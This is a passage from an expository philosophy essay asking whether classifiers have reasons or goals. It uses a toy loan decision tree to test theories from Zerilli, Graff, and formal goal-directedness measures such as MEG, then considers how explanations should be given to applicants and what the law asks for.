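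Zerilli still thinks the goal helps explain what the classifier does. Suppose a parole officer believes that certain facts about a prisoner make reoffending likely. We can't predict her recommendation from this belief unless we also know that she wants to assess prisoners accurately. If she has a secret connection to the prisoner, she might recommend release anyway. Zerilli says that a network has no ulterior motives, so we can safely assume that it will act on its beliefs. But he thinks we are still making an assumption, even if it is a safe one.

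We can test this on the loan tree by asking what the claim "it wants to predict default" adds to the rule about missed payments. Taken literally, the claim suggests that the tree tries to answer "default" as often as possible, which is false. A more charitable reading is that the tree wants to predict correctly who will default.

Assuming that the tree wants to be right does have some predictive value for a person who does not know the rule. Suppose she knows what happened to each of the 100 past borrowers. On that assumption, she will expect the tree to label the 40 defaulters "default" and the 60 repayers "repaid", and she will predict its label correctly 80 times out of 100. If she had guessed "repaid" every time, she would have been right only 60 times.

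But she could make the same 80 correct predictions by assuming that the lender had trained the tree to be accurate and that the training had mostly worked. That is the design stance, and it does not require the tree to want anything. Once she learns the rule, she can predict all 100 labels, so assuming that the tree has a desire adds nothing to her predictions. If she kept relying on that assumption, she would still get 20 wrong.

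The parole officer is different because she could act differently on the same belief, depending on what she wants. The tree's forecast of 75% is already its output, so there is no later step at which a goal could make a difference. The lender's software does have a later step, in which it compares the forecast with a cut-off. Zerilli's argument therefore works better for the whole system than for the trained function, though the goal still comes from the lender.

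Knowing the goal could also help someone interpret the tree's numbers. If an engineer found the tree in an unlabelled file, she might not know whether 75% was a risk of default or a chance of repayment. Telling her that the tree was for predicting default would settle this. This fits Zerilli's claim that a system's purpose shapes what we expect of it, "however trivially". But the purpose she learned would be the lender's, and a tool such as a hammer can have a purpose in that sense without having desires.

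In a footnote, Zerilli suggests that a network might have wants more like a thermostat's. If one input strongly supports a certain category and another input points the other way but doesn't change the result, we could say that the network wants to assign that category.

The small loan network can illustrate this if we add an input that subtracts 0.5 from the total for borrowers with a high income. Maria's missed payments give her a total of 1.10. If she has a high income, the total falls to 0.60 and her forecast from 75% to about 65%, so the label is still "default". It stays the same only because the subtraction is too small to change it. If high income subtracted 1.5 instead, the forecast would fall to about 40% and the label would change to "repaid". The network would do nothing to change it back, whereas a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window. A network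 with feedback connections, whose activity returned to the same pattern after a disturbance, would be a better example of what Zerilli has in mind.

He says that people can explain simple models, such as decision trees and regressions, clearly without describing them as agents. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the simpler a system is, the deeper the explanation we should expect. For the loan tree, one sentence about missed payments is a complete explanation.

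### Graff's objections

*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff 2025) rejects Zerilli's approach even for complicated networks. A reason explanation gives someone's motivating reason, the consideration in light of which they acted. There are two main families of views about what this involves, and Graff argues that neither fits the methods people use to explain classifiers.

On causal or dispositional views, a motivating reason explains an action through the agent's states or dispositions, but the agent must also see the consideration as counting in favour of the action. Suppose reading about missed payments puts a loan officer in a bad mood, which leads him to refuse Maria. The missed payments caused the refusal but were not his reason for it. Graff argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could provide the necessary attitude.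 Snow raises the husky classifier's score for "wolf", but this does not show that the classifier treats snow as a good reason to give that answer.

On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed good from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff points out that anyone who gives such an explanation should be able to answer further questions about why the decision made sense, and must be able to assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs they can recognise. If Maria asks why her missed payments mattered more than her income, a loan officer might say that people who have struggled with one debt often struggle with the next, and that the bank cannot afford many losses. The only accurate answer about the tree is that splitting on missed payments reduced impurity more than splitting on income. This explains how the rule got there, but the tree could not consider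 it a good reason.

Graff concludes that we should think of these methods as giving other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Talking about a system's reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on it too much. Suppose Maria missed her payments because she was in hospital. If a manager hears that the system's reason for refusing her was her missed payments, he might assume that it had considered possible excuses, as an experienced loan officer would, even though the tree has no input for them.

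Graff's 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, makes the broader claim that neither today's AI systems nor any we can now foresee have moral reasons, because such systems stand outside our "form of life". By contrast, *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons* (Logins, 2025) proposes that explanation methods might improve by shifting from causes toward reasons.

Zerilli has a good reply to the first objection. He means that something in our interpretation of a machine plays the role that a belief plays in our interpretation of a person. He says he does not think machines literally have beliefs and desires, so their absence from the network does not refute him.

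He could answer the second objection by saying that the explanation doesn't have to contain the relevant standards. People who know about parole or lending can supply those themselves, just as people who know about wolves can see that snow is a bad reason. The husky example also shows that describing a network's reasons can make people trust it less. Experiments with users are needed to find out how often such descriptions lead to over-reliance.

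These replies are reasonable, but they lose much of what makes a reason explanation distinctive. Suppose that saying the network believes snow indicates a wolf only means that people can predict its labels by assuming it has that belief. Graff could then accept the prediction and still prefer to call the explanation causal. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the word "reason" helps or misleads users.

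The argument from parity is also weaker than it first appears. Zerilli allows that people's stated reasons may be a poor guide to their choices, and he sees no basis for thinking that a network's "reasons" would be a worse guide to its behaviour. But a loan officer who gives Maria a reason also makes a kind of commitment. If he accepts the next applicant with three missed payments, Maria can complain that he is inconsistent, and he may change how he makes decisions. Giving reasons can therefore improve a person's later decisions even when the original account was not entirely accurate. An explanation of a network does not change the network unless somebody retrains it.

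### Reasons without desires

Some philosophers have tried to attribute reasons to a classifier without also attributing desires to it. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a practical problem about responsibility. Herbert, a manager, has to choose among job applicants with the help of a system that ranks them. He thinks April is one of the best three because she has excellent grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation.

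Herbert cannot tell whether to trust it. The system might be biased against April because she is a Black woman, or it might be relying on a tendency of people with her combination of qualifications to leave quickly for better jobs. If he follows a biased recommendation and cannot detect the bias, Baum and colleagues argue, he is not morally responsible for discriminating against her. If he could compare the system's reasons with his own, he could settle the disagreement sensibly and take responsibility for the decision.

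They accept that a motivating reason is a consideration that counts in favour of something from the agent's point of view, but deny that this requires awareness. On their "functional picture", a system's motivating reasons are pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. If this role is just to make a difference to the output, Maria's missed payments are the loan tree's reason for its forecast, and her income is not. This fits ordinary speech and does not require the tree to want an accurate forecast.

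But such a broad definition of the role would include very simple devices. The presence of smoke would be a smoke alarm's motivating reason for making a noise. A stricter definition might exclude the alarm, but it would need a further condition on what a system does with its information, and Graff's objections apply there.

Herbert could manage without the stricter definition. He needs to know which facts about April lowered her ranking and what the ranking is supposed to measure. If it measures how long people are likely to stay, he might decide April is worth hiring anyway. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of explanation could also make him responsible if he interpreted them properly. They prefer reasons because people already use them to settle disagreements. This is a good argument for presenting the information in a form Herbert can compare with his own reasons, but it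 doesn't settle whether the system has reasons.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) defines reasons mathematically. It covers only epistemic reasons, which are reasons to believe something, as dark clouds are a reason to believe it will rain. It treats each neuron in a network as a reason that can support many propositions with different strengths.

To calculate the strengths, an analyst first chooses a set of possible situations and records the neuron's activation in each one. The analyst then multiplies the probability of each situation by e raised to the power of that activation and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This makes situations with high activations more probable. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is:

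½ × ln(new odds of A / old odds of A)

A positive result means that the neuron speaks for A, and a negative result means that it speaks against A.

We can apply this to the output neuron of the original loan network. Its activation is 1.10 for borrowers with two or more missed payments and −1.61 for the others, so the analyst multiplies the weight of each borrower in the first group by about 3 and in the second by about 0.2. The total weight of the 40 defaulters, 30 of whom are in the first group, becomes 30 × 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 92, and that of the repayers becomes 10 × 3 + 50 × 0.2 = 40. The odds of default therefore rise from 40/60 to 92/40. The table also includes two other propositions, based on the earlier assumption that 30 borrowers in the first group and 20 in the second have low incomes.

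| Proposition | Old odds | New odds | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The borrower has missed two or more payments | 0.67 | 10 | 1.35 |
| The borrower will default | 0.67 | 2.30 | 0.62 |
| The borrower has a low income | 1 | 2.47 | 0.45 |

The neuron supports the proposition about missed payments most strongly because it responds only to missed payments. It also supports the proposition that the borrower has a low income, even though the network has no information about income, because low income and missed payments tend to go together among these borrowers. The strength of this support shows what someone could infer from the neuron's activation, which may differ from what the network uses. In the same way, a barometer reading supports the proposition that it will rain.

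Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore also tested the effect of changing the activations. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used 1,024 labelled images as the possible situations. For each digit, they found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against it and pushed their activations in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, this always made the network stop giving the correct answer. Making the network choose a particular wrong answer was harder. Altering the neurons that counted most strongly for the chosen digit worked about 60% of the time for most digits.

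They ran a similar test on a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Altering ten neurons changed its answer from positive to negative in 97.9% of cases and from negative to positive in 98.6%, which suggests that the method can find neurons that influence the answer. Success at steering the digit network toward a chosen answer is better evidence that the strengths carry some information about content, because a large enough disturbance might change any network's answer about an image.

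Graff's objections do not apply directly to this account, because they concern motivating reasons. Graff's dissertation even develops a formal model in which reasons have numerical values, and suggests that a training procedure like a neural network's could learn them. The account also does not imply that a network has any motives. In Hornischer and Leitgeb's sense, the loan network can have a reason to believe that Maria will default without having any reason to refuse her a loan.

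## Can goal-directedness be measured, and what do the measures say of classifiers?

On Dennett's view, we are justified in assuming that a system has beliefs and desires if this helps us predict what it will do. Several groups of researchers have tried to turn this idea into a formal measure of goal-directedness, the degree to which we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues some outcome. They had in mind agents such as a robot or a mouse looking for cheese, but their definitions apply to anything with inputs and outputs, so we can work out what they imply about the loan tree.

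### Comparing the best goal with the best rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the action that best serves that goal. An observer starts with even odds on the two descriptions, watches the system, and updates the odds by Bayes' rule. The odds then favour whichever description gave the observed behaviour a higher probability.

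The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions predicted each move from the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent descriptions were based on the assumption that it was heading for one of the balloons. The table shows how surprising each path was under the two descriptions, measured in nats (minus the natural logarithm of the probability). A lower number means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 nats means one description made the path ten times as probable as the other did.

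| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A rule about turning at walls predicts the wall-following triangle's path far better than any of the four balloon goals does, even though the triangle may seem to want to avoid the walls. The agent description fits the balloon-switching path better than the device description only if it allows the goal to change. With one fixed goal, the agent description's figure is 92.1, which is worse than the device description's.

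Orseau and colleagues did not test a classifier, but their formulas can be applied to the loan tree by hand. Suppose an observer watches the tree label the 100 past borrowers. The device formula handles each group separately, giving the 40 identical labels in one group a probability of 1/41 and the 60 in the other a probability of 1/61. The probability of all 100 labels is then 1/2,501, or 7.8 nats. The agent formula, with the single goal of choosing the likelier label, gives the same 100 labels a probability of 1/101, or 4.6 nats. The observer should therefore be 96% confident that the loan tree is an agent.

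That is a strange conclusion about a single if-then test, and it depends on what the observer already knows. To use the agent formula, the observer must know which action best serves the goal in each situation. On the grid, that means knowing where the balloons and walls are. In the loan case, it means knowing which outcome is more common in each group of borrowers, which is enough to write down the tree's rule. The agent formula therefore had the rule built in, while the device formula had to be fitted to the labels to find it.

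Suppose instead that the observer doesn't know which group defaults more often. Four rules are possible, because each group could get either label. The goal of being right determines a rule only when combined with a belief about which outcome is more common in each group, and four such beliefs are possible. If both descriptions allow for the same rate of random mistakes, they predict the labels equally well and the odds stay even. If the observer also considers the goals of always answering "default" and always answering "repaid", only one of the three goals fits the labels, and the device description becomes three times as likely as the other.

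So when the rule has to be learned under both descriptions, the mechanical one does at least as well as the goal-based one, and usually better. This is because the tree labels each borrower separately, so its outputs do not affect its later inputs. Each of the triangle's moves, by contrast, changes where it will be next, so one goal and a map can explain a long and varied series of moves. The goal of being right cannot explain any of the tree's labels until somebody specifies the right label for that borrower's group, and a list of those labels by group is the tree's rule.

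A short statement of a large neural network's goal helps an observer predict its behaviour only if the observer can work out which outputs achieve that goal. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo. Describing it mechanically would mostly mean listing its weights, whereas its goal of winning is very simple to state. The rules of Go are also short, and a computer can find good moves from them by searching. An image classifier's goal of labelling pictures correctly is just as simple to state, but only an observer who can already recognise pandas can use it to predict which pictures the network will label "panda".

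### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to comparing descriptions. If a system has only a few possible behaviours, as the loan tree does, its rule is already so short that stating a goal cannot shorten it. The method also relies only on what a system actually does, so it can wrongly attribute the goal of stopping water to a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

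They propose instead to count a system as an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its behaviour. The rock would not behave differently if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares. The cheese is in the right square 90% of the time and in the left square 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is in the left square 90% of the time, these figures are reversed. A mouse that wants the cheese will start heading left once it has had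 enough trials to notice the change.

The experimenter can also cut causal links to find out what the mouse is adapting for. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to how slippery the ice was. This would show that it values its position only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such checks into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to the changes.

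By this definition the frozen loan tree is not an agent, and neither is a thermostat, since it does not adapt to being connected to an air conditioner. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most reinforcement learning policies once training has finished. But they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. The loan tree can be treated the same way:

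| Change | Frozen tree | Tree retrained after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Only 8 of 40 borrowers with two or more missed payments now default | Still labels them "default" | Labels them "repaid" |
| The training software starts rewarding wrong labels | Gives the same labels | Reverses its labels |
| The lender's software starts approving people with high forecasts | Gives the same labels | Gives the same labels |

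The tree and its training procedure together adapt to the first two changes, so they form an agent whose goal is to score well against the records. They do not adapt to the third, because the lender's use of the forecasts does not affect the training. Avoiding bad loans is therefore a goal only of a larger system that includes the lender, who would presumably notice the losses and fix the software. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and the loan tree gets all of its goal-directedness that way.

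A later theorem by Richens and Everitt, which Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, concerns what a system must be like to adapt this well. If a system is told about each change in its environment and always responds with a nearly optimal decision, then anyone who knows its goal can use its decisions to work out an approximately correct causal model of the relevant part of the environment. The theorem covers decisions that do not alter the environment, so a forecaster could satisfy its conditions. For example, a loan officer who hears each month what share of borrowers like Maria are defaulting could change Maria's label whenever the share crossed 50%. The tree has no input for this share, so if it fell to 20%, the tree would still output "default" and be right 20% of the time, when the opposite label would be right 80% of the time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think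 that the tree contains a causal model of borrowers.

### How much does assuming a goal improve our predictions?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that whether the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent depends on how the researcher draws the causal diagram. In the mouse example, it finds an agent if the researcher has marked certain variables as "mechanisms", but not if the researcher has drawn essentially the same model without them. They also want a measure that comes in degrees, and propose one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

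To calculate it, an analyst first picks a candidate goal, in the form of a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. The next step is to work out how a system pursuing that goal would behave at each level of competence, while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. For a single decision, the probability of choosing option d given input s is:

P(d | s) = e^(β × expected utility of d given s) / the sum of the same expression over all options

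The number β stands for competence. When β is zero, the system chooses at random. As β grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably, and when β is negative it favours the worst. The analyst finds the β that best predicts the system's real behaviour. The score is the average gain in predictive accuracy over random guessing:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln P(actual choice | input) − ln(1 / number of options)]

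MacDermott and colleagues begin with a mouse that can see whether the cheese is on its left or right. If it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, its score for the goal of getting cheese is 0.19 nats. If it always does, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

For the loan tree, let the utility be 1 if the label matches what the borrower did and 0 otherwise. Among borrowers with two or more missed payments, "default" has an expected utility of 0.75 and "repaid" has 0.25. Among the others, "repaid" has an expected utility of about 0.83 and "default" has about 0.17. The table shows the probability of the tree's actual labels at several values of β.

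| β | Two or more missed payments: "default" | Fewer: "repaid" | Gain over guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 62% | 66% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 92% | 97% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.690 |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 0.693 |

The loan tree therefore scores ln 2, the same as the mouse that always goes toward the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that no system choosing between two options can score higher on a single decision, and that a system reaches this maximum if its behaviour is the only optimal one. The tree reaches it even though it mislabels 20 of the 100 borrowers, because the score depends on whether each label was the best guess given the input.

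The condition that no other behaviour is equally good affects the score of the tree that the lender trained on income alone. Exactly half of that tree's low-income group defaulted, so both labels are equally good there, and assuming the goal does not help predict which one the tree gives. Only the high-income half of the borrowers contributes to the score, which is about 0.35 nats. The lender trained both trees in the same way and with the same objective, so their scores differ because of the data, not because of a difference in motivation.

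### High scores and zero scores

Suppose a programmer swaps the loan tree's two labels, so that it predicts "repaid" for Maria and "default" for borrowers with fewer missed payments. The tree is then wrong about 80 of the 100 borrowers. If the candidate goal is to be wrong, these labels are the only optimal ones, so the swapped tree scores ln 2. The original tree gets the same score when the candidate goal is to be right, so by this measure the two trees are equally directed at their respective goals.

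The swapped tree also scores ln 2 for the goal of being right, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a system that does as badly as possible at a goal scores as high as one that does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident. For anyone who wants to avoid this, they suggest a signed version of the measure, which would give the swapped tree −ln 2 for the goal of being right and ln 2 for the goal of being wrong.

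The measure rules out some goals. Suppose the tree's goal is for applicants to have high incomes. Its labels cannot change anyone's income, so every way of labelling people serves this goal equally well. Assuming this goal therefore predicts the labels no better than random guessing, and the tree scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that this holds for any utility that a system's choices cannot affect. The tree also scores zero for the goal of reducing defaults, as long as its forecasts don't influence who defaults.

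Their experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. In one experiment, they made the agent's moves increasingly random. The score for the grid's built-in reward was 2.4 nats when 10% of the moves were random, 0.2 at 50%, and almost zero at 80%. They also trained a neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the moves, and the score for that function fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then to 0.1.

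In the other experiment, the agent always behaved optimally, but the researchers made its task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. For the built-in reward, the score was 37.8 nats with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues explain the general decline this way: when more ways of behaving achieve a goal, achieving it is weaker evidence that a system was pursuing it. This does not explain the small rise from three squares to four. Scores for the best utility function the neural network could find stayed between 32 and 36 nats, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to have a narrower goal.

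These results support treating the score as evidence that a classifier's behavior is not accidental. For the loan tree, a score of 0.69 nats means that we can predict its labels much better by assuming it has the goal of being right than by tossing a coin. But a coin toss is a weak baseline. Knowing the rule about missed payments improves prediction by exactly the same amount, so the score does not show that assuming the goal adds any information beyond the rule.

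The score also depends on how the analyst describes the output, even if the tree stays the same. If the analyst treats the output as a forecast in whole percentage points instead of a label, the tree has 101 options. Its forecasts of 75% and 17% are the only ones that minimize squared error, so its score for that goal rises to ln 101, or about 4.6 nats.

A change in the borrowers can also greatly affect the score. If only 20% of people with two or more missed payments now default, predicting "default" is wrong for most of them. The frozen tree's score for matching the outcomes then falls from 0.69 to about 0.03, and retraining would bring it back to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes a system only in the conditions where it has been observed, and suggest that changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious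 ones.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Testing one goal at a time does not show which goal, if any, the system has. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that behaviour cannot settle this without further assumptions. The paper calls whatever turns a goal into behaviour a "planner". A perfectly rational planner always chooses the best action, while a human planner has biases and makes mistakes. The first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. The proof is that one possible planner ignores the goal and produces the behaviour anyway.

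All of these descriptions fit the loan tree:

| Supposed goal | Supposed planner |
|---|---|
| Match the true outcome | Chooses the label most likely to achieve the goal |
| Be wrong | Chooses the label least likely to achieve the goal |
| Label people by whether they have missed two or more payments | Does exactly that |
| None | Applies the rule about missed payments |

The descriptions all predict the same label for any possible applicant, so watching more applicants would not help. Choosing the simplest description would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, assuming a reasonable programming language. By this measure, descriptions like the last two in the table are among the simplest, because they contain little more than the behaviour itself. The second description is about as simple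 as the first, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

A similar problem arises when we know neither a system's goals nor its beliefs. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of the two. Suppose a loan officer approves applicants with a reported default risk of up to 25% and rejects the rest. If she believes the reports, she must consider a default three times as bad as a repayment is good. If she gives defaults and repayments equal weight, she must believe the real risk is twice what the reports say.

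Armstrong and Mindermann were writing mainly about people, so their argument does not single out classifiers as lacking goals. They infer that people agree about one another's goals because they share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The formal measures rely on similar assumptions. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally to changes, and MacDermott and colleagues assume that mistakes follow a particular pattern.

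Still, we have good independent reasons to believe that the loan officer wants something, since she can tell us what it is and does many other things to get it. Describing her as only following a rule would leave that out. The same description of the loan tree leaves nothing out, because we can read the whole tree and it contains only the rule.

### Does a measure have to be objective?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure". In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

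They argue that there is no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific one. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. The same problem arises with the loan tree, which scores ln 2 (about 0.69) both for predicting who will default and for reporting who has missed two or more payments. If borrowers like Maria stop defaulting, the first score falls to 0.03 and the second stays at 0.69. But the goal that now scores higher, reporting missed payments, merely restates the tree's rule.

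Some of their other examples are less convincing. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy for finding cheese as any other. They say this makes the definition too permissive. But MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, as they acknowledge in a footnote. They object that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that grid, so it doesn't prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese. This is true, but MacDermott and colleagues already say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not necessarily mean there isn't one.

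Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They admit that the failure might be due to the kind of classifier they used. A simpler check, running each network on a few examples from both tasks, would probably show which one it had learned. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that networks contain no trace of what they learned to do, although it shows that the trace can be hard to read from raw weights.

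In 2025, Everitt and colleagues proposed a newer measure for large language models, which tries to separate what a system can do from how willing it is to do it. Researchers first measure the system's abilities in controlled tests, then calculate how well it could do on a larger task if it used those abilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. The loan tree would presumably get a perfect score, but trivially, because it can do only one thing and does it every time. There is no gap between its ability and its performance that a lack of motivation could explain.

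Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. This seems right, because a score can be relative to a candidate goal without being arbitrary. Two analysts who agree on the goal, the options and the population should calculate the same number.

For example, a regulator might worry that a lender's model sorts applicants by income. The candidate goal would be to label every low-income applicant "default" and everyone else "repaid". Suppose 30 of the 40 borrowers with two or more missed payments have low incomes, as do 20 of the other 60. The loan tree's labels then agree with this goal for 70 of the 100 borrowers, which gives a score of about 0.08 nats. The tree trained on income alone would score 0.69 if it labelled its low-income group "default". That would be a good reason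 for the regulator to look more closely at the income tree, even though neither tree wants anything.

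## What should people be told when they ask why a model decided as it did?

A regulator can work with goal-directedness scores, but Maria wants an answer in words. Whether the answer is good depends on how people ordinarily explain behaviour and on what the law and fairness entitle her to know.

### Reasons and mere causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle argues in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004) that people explain intentional and unintentional behaviour differently. If a loan officer sneezes, people look for a cause, such as dust. If he refuses a loan, they usually cite the beliefs and desires he acted on, such as his belief that the applicant would not repay and his desire to avoid a loss. Malle calls these his reasons. People may also mention the background to those reasons, such as a similar loan that went wrong last year, even if he was not thinking about it at the time.

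Tim Miller brought this work to the attention of AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of social science research on explanation. He draws on Maartje de Graaf and Malle's argument that because people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the same kinds of explanation for the agents' behavior as for human behavior.

If the lender tells Maria that it refused her "because of three missed payments", she could easily mistake the cause of the tree's forecast for a loan officer's reason for refusing her.

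### How people explain a self-driving car

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) studied how people explain the behaviour of cars and which explanations they prefer. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road.

In the first study, 54 people each watched seven animations. The researchers told half of them that the blue car was self-driving, and called it simply a car for the other half. For each animation, participants described what the car did and then answered three more questions:

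- why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal (a "teleological" question, meaning one about purpose)
- how the situation influenced it (a "mechanistic" question)
- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (a "counterfactual" question)

In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 of the resulting explanations. They rated answers to the teleological and mechanistic questions slightly higher in quality than answers to the counterfactual question (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10, respectively). They also judged how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which question had prompted it. This judgement was the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found the explanation.

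People often mentioned purposes even when the researchers had asked only for a description. Of 361 descriptions, 138 contained phrases such as "wait to" or "in order to". Telling the writers that the car was self-driving did not detectably change how much purpose raters found in their explanations or how they rated the quality.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because only the writers received different descriptions of the car. Several of the questions the raters answered described the car as self-driving in every case, so the study did not test whether people judge the same explanation differently when they think a human is driving. The ratings also measure satisfaction, and Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether explanations that mention goals help people predict what a car will do.

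We should be cautious about extending these findings to a classifier that only assigns labels. The blue car was moving through traffic toward a destination the writers knew, and the loan tree does nothing that resembles this.

Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne (2023) with a simple algorithm that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some participants read that five units of alcohol had caused the person to be over the limit. Others read that the person would have been under it after three units, and they found this counterfactual explanation more satisfying. So the preference in the car study may not hold for simple classifiers. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to treat a complex system as an agent, and then want to hear about its goals. However, Celar and Byrne's comparison did not include an explanation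 that cited goals, so it does not show how people would rate one for a classifier.

It is also unclear how much explanations help people predict a model's outputs. Gyevnar and colleagues cite studies in which counterfactuals helped. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) cites others in which people who saw counterfactuals or scores for the importance of each input did no better.

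Gyevnar and colleagues think that purposes can matter when a classifier is involved. They suggest that someone who is refused credit may reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's monetary goals, and not only the weights in a regression. Because those goals are the bank's, it can explain them to applicants without attributing any goals to the model.

### What listeners add to an explanation

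In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) consider an explanation successful if nothing the system does later contradicts what a person came to believe after hearing it.

They argue that people understand events by imagining actors who represent the world in some way. Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a bump in the road threw it off course. The misread speed limit is part of how the car represents the world, and the debris caused that representation. The bump helped cause the crash without affecting the representation. If an explanation leaves out one of these parts, listeners may fill it in incorrectly.

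If the lender tells Maria only that her missed payments were the most important factor, she may imagine what a person would have thought on seeing them and conclude that the system considers her careless or dishonest. But the tree's forecast of 75% is the closest thing it has to a view of her. The lender's answer also leaves out the cut-off, which has the same role as the bump. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% would get Maria her loan without changing the forecast.

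Technical training does not prevent this kind of mistake. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which both non-experts and computer science students learning about AI attributed human-like mental powers to AI systems based on explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language, which is unfortunate because that is what most applicants need.

Jacovi and colleagues list three ways to deal with the problem. Designers can adapt a system to what people assume about it, communicate its abilities more accurately, or make clear that it has no mind, as people do when they explain how planes fly. The last approach suits something as simple as the loan tree.

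Mental language can also hide who is responsible. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after an accident, a company could draw attention away from the designers by describing what its car wanted. A lender could do the same by telling Maria that "the system was not confident in you", even though its own managers had set the cut-off.

### Does the law ask for motives?

Public authorities often have to give reasons for their decisions. The law of England and Wales imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often require them, and so do courts when they need them to scrutinise a decision. In the United States, a court can reject an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

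Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that authorities cannot fully meet this demand if they rely on models whose predictions nobody can understand or check. Their objection could apply to a public lender that used a deep network to decide who gets a government loan, but it would not apply to one that used the loan tree, because they exclude models that people can readily understand.

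One defence of such models is that designers can explain how they built them. Sarid and Ben-Zvi compare this to an official who refuses a benefits claim and will say only who appointed her, under which laws, and how she avoids bias. All of that may be true, but the claimant still does not know why the official refused the claim.

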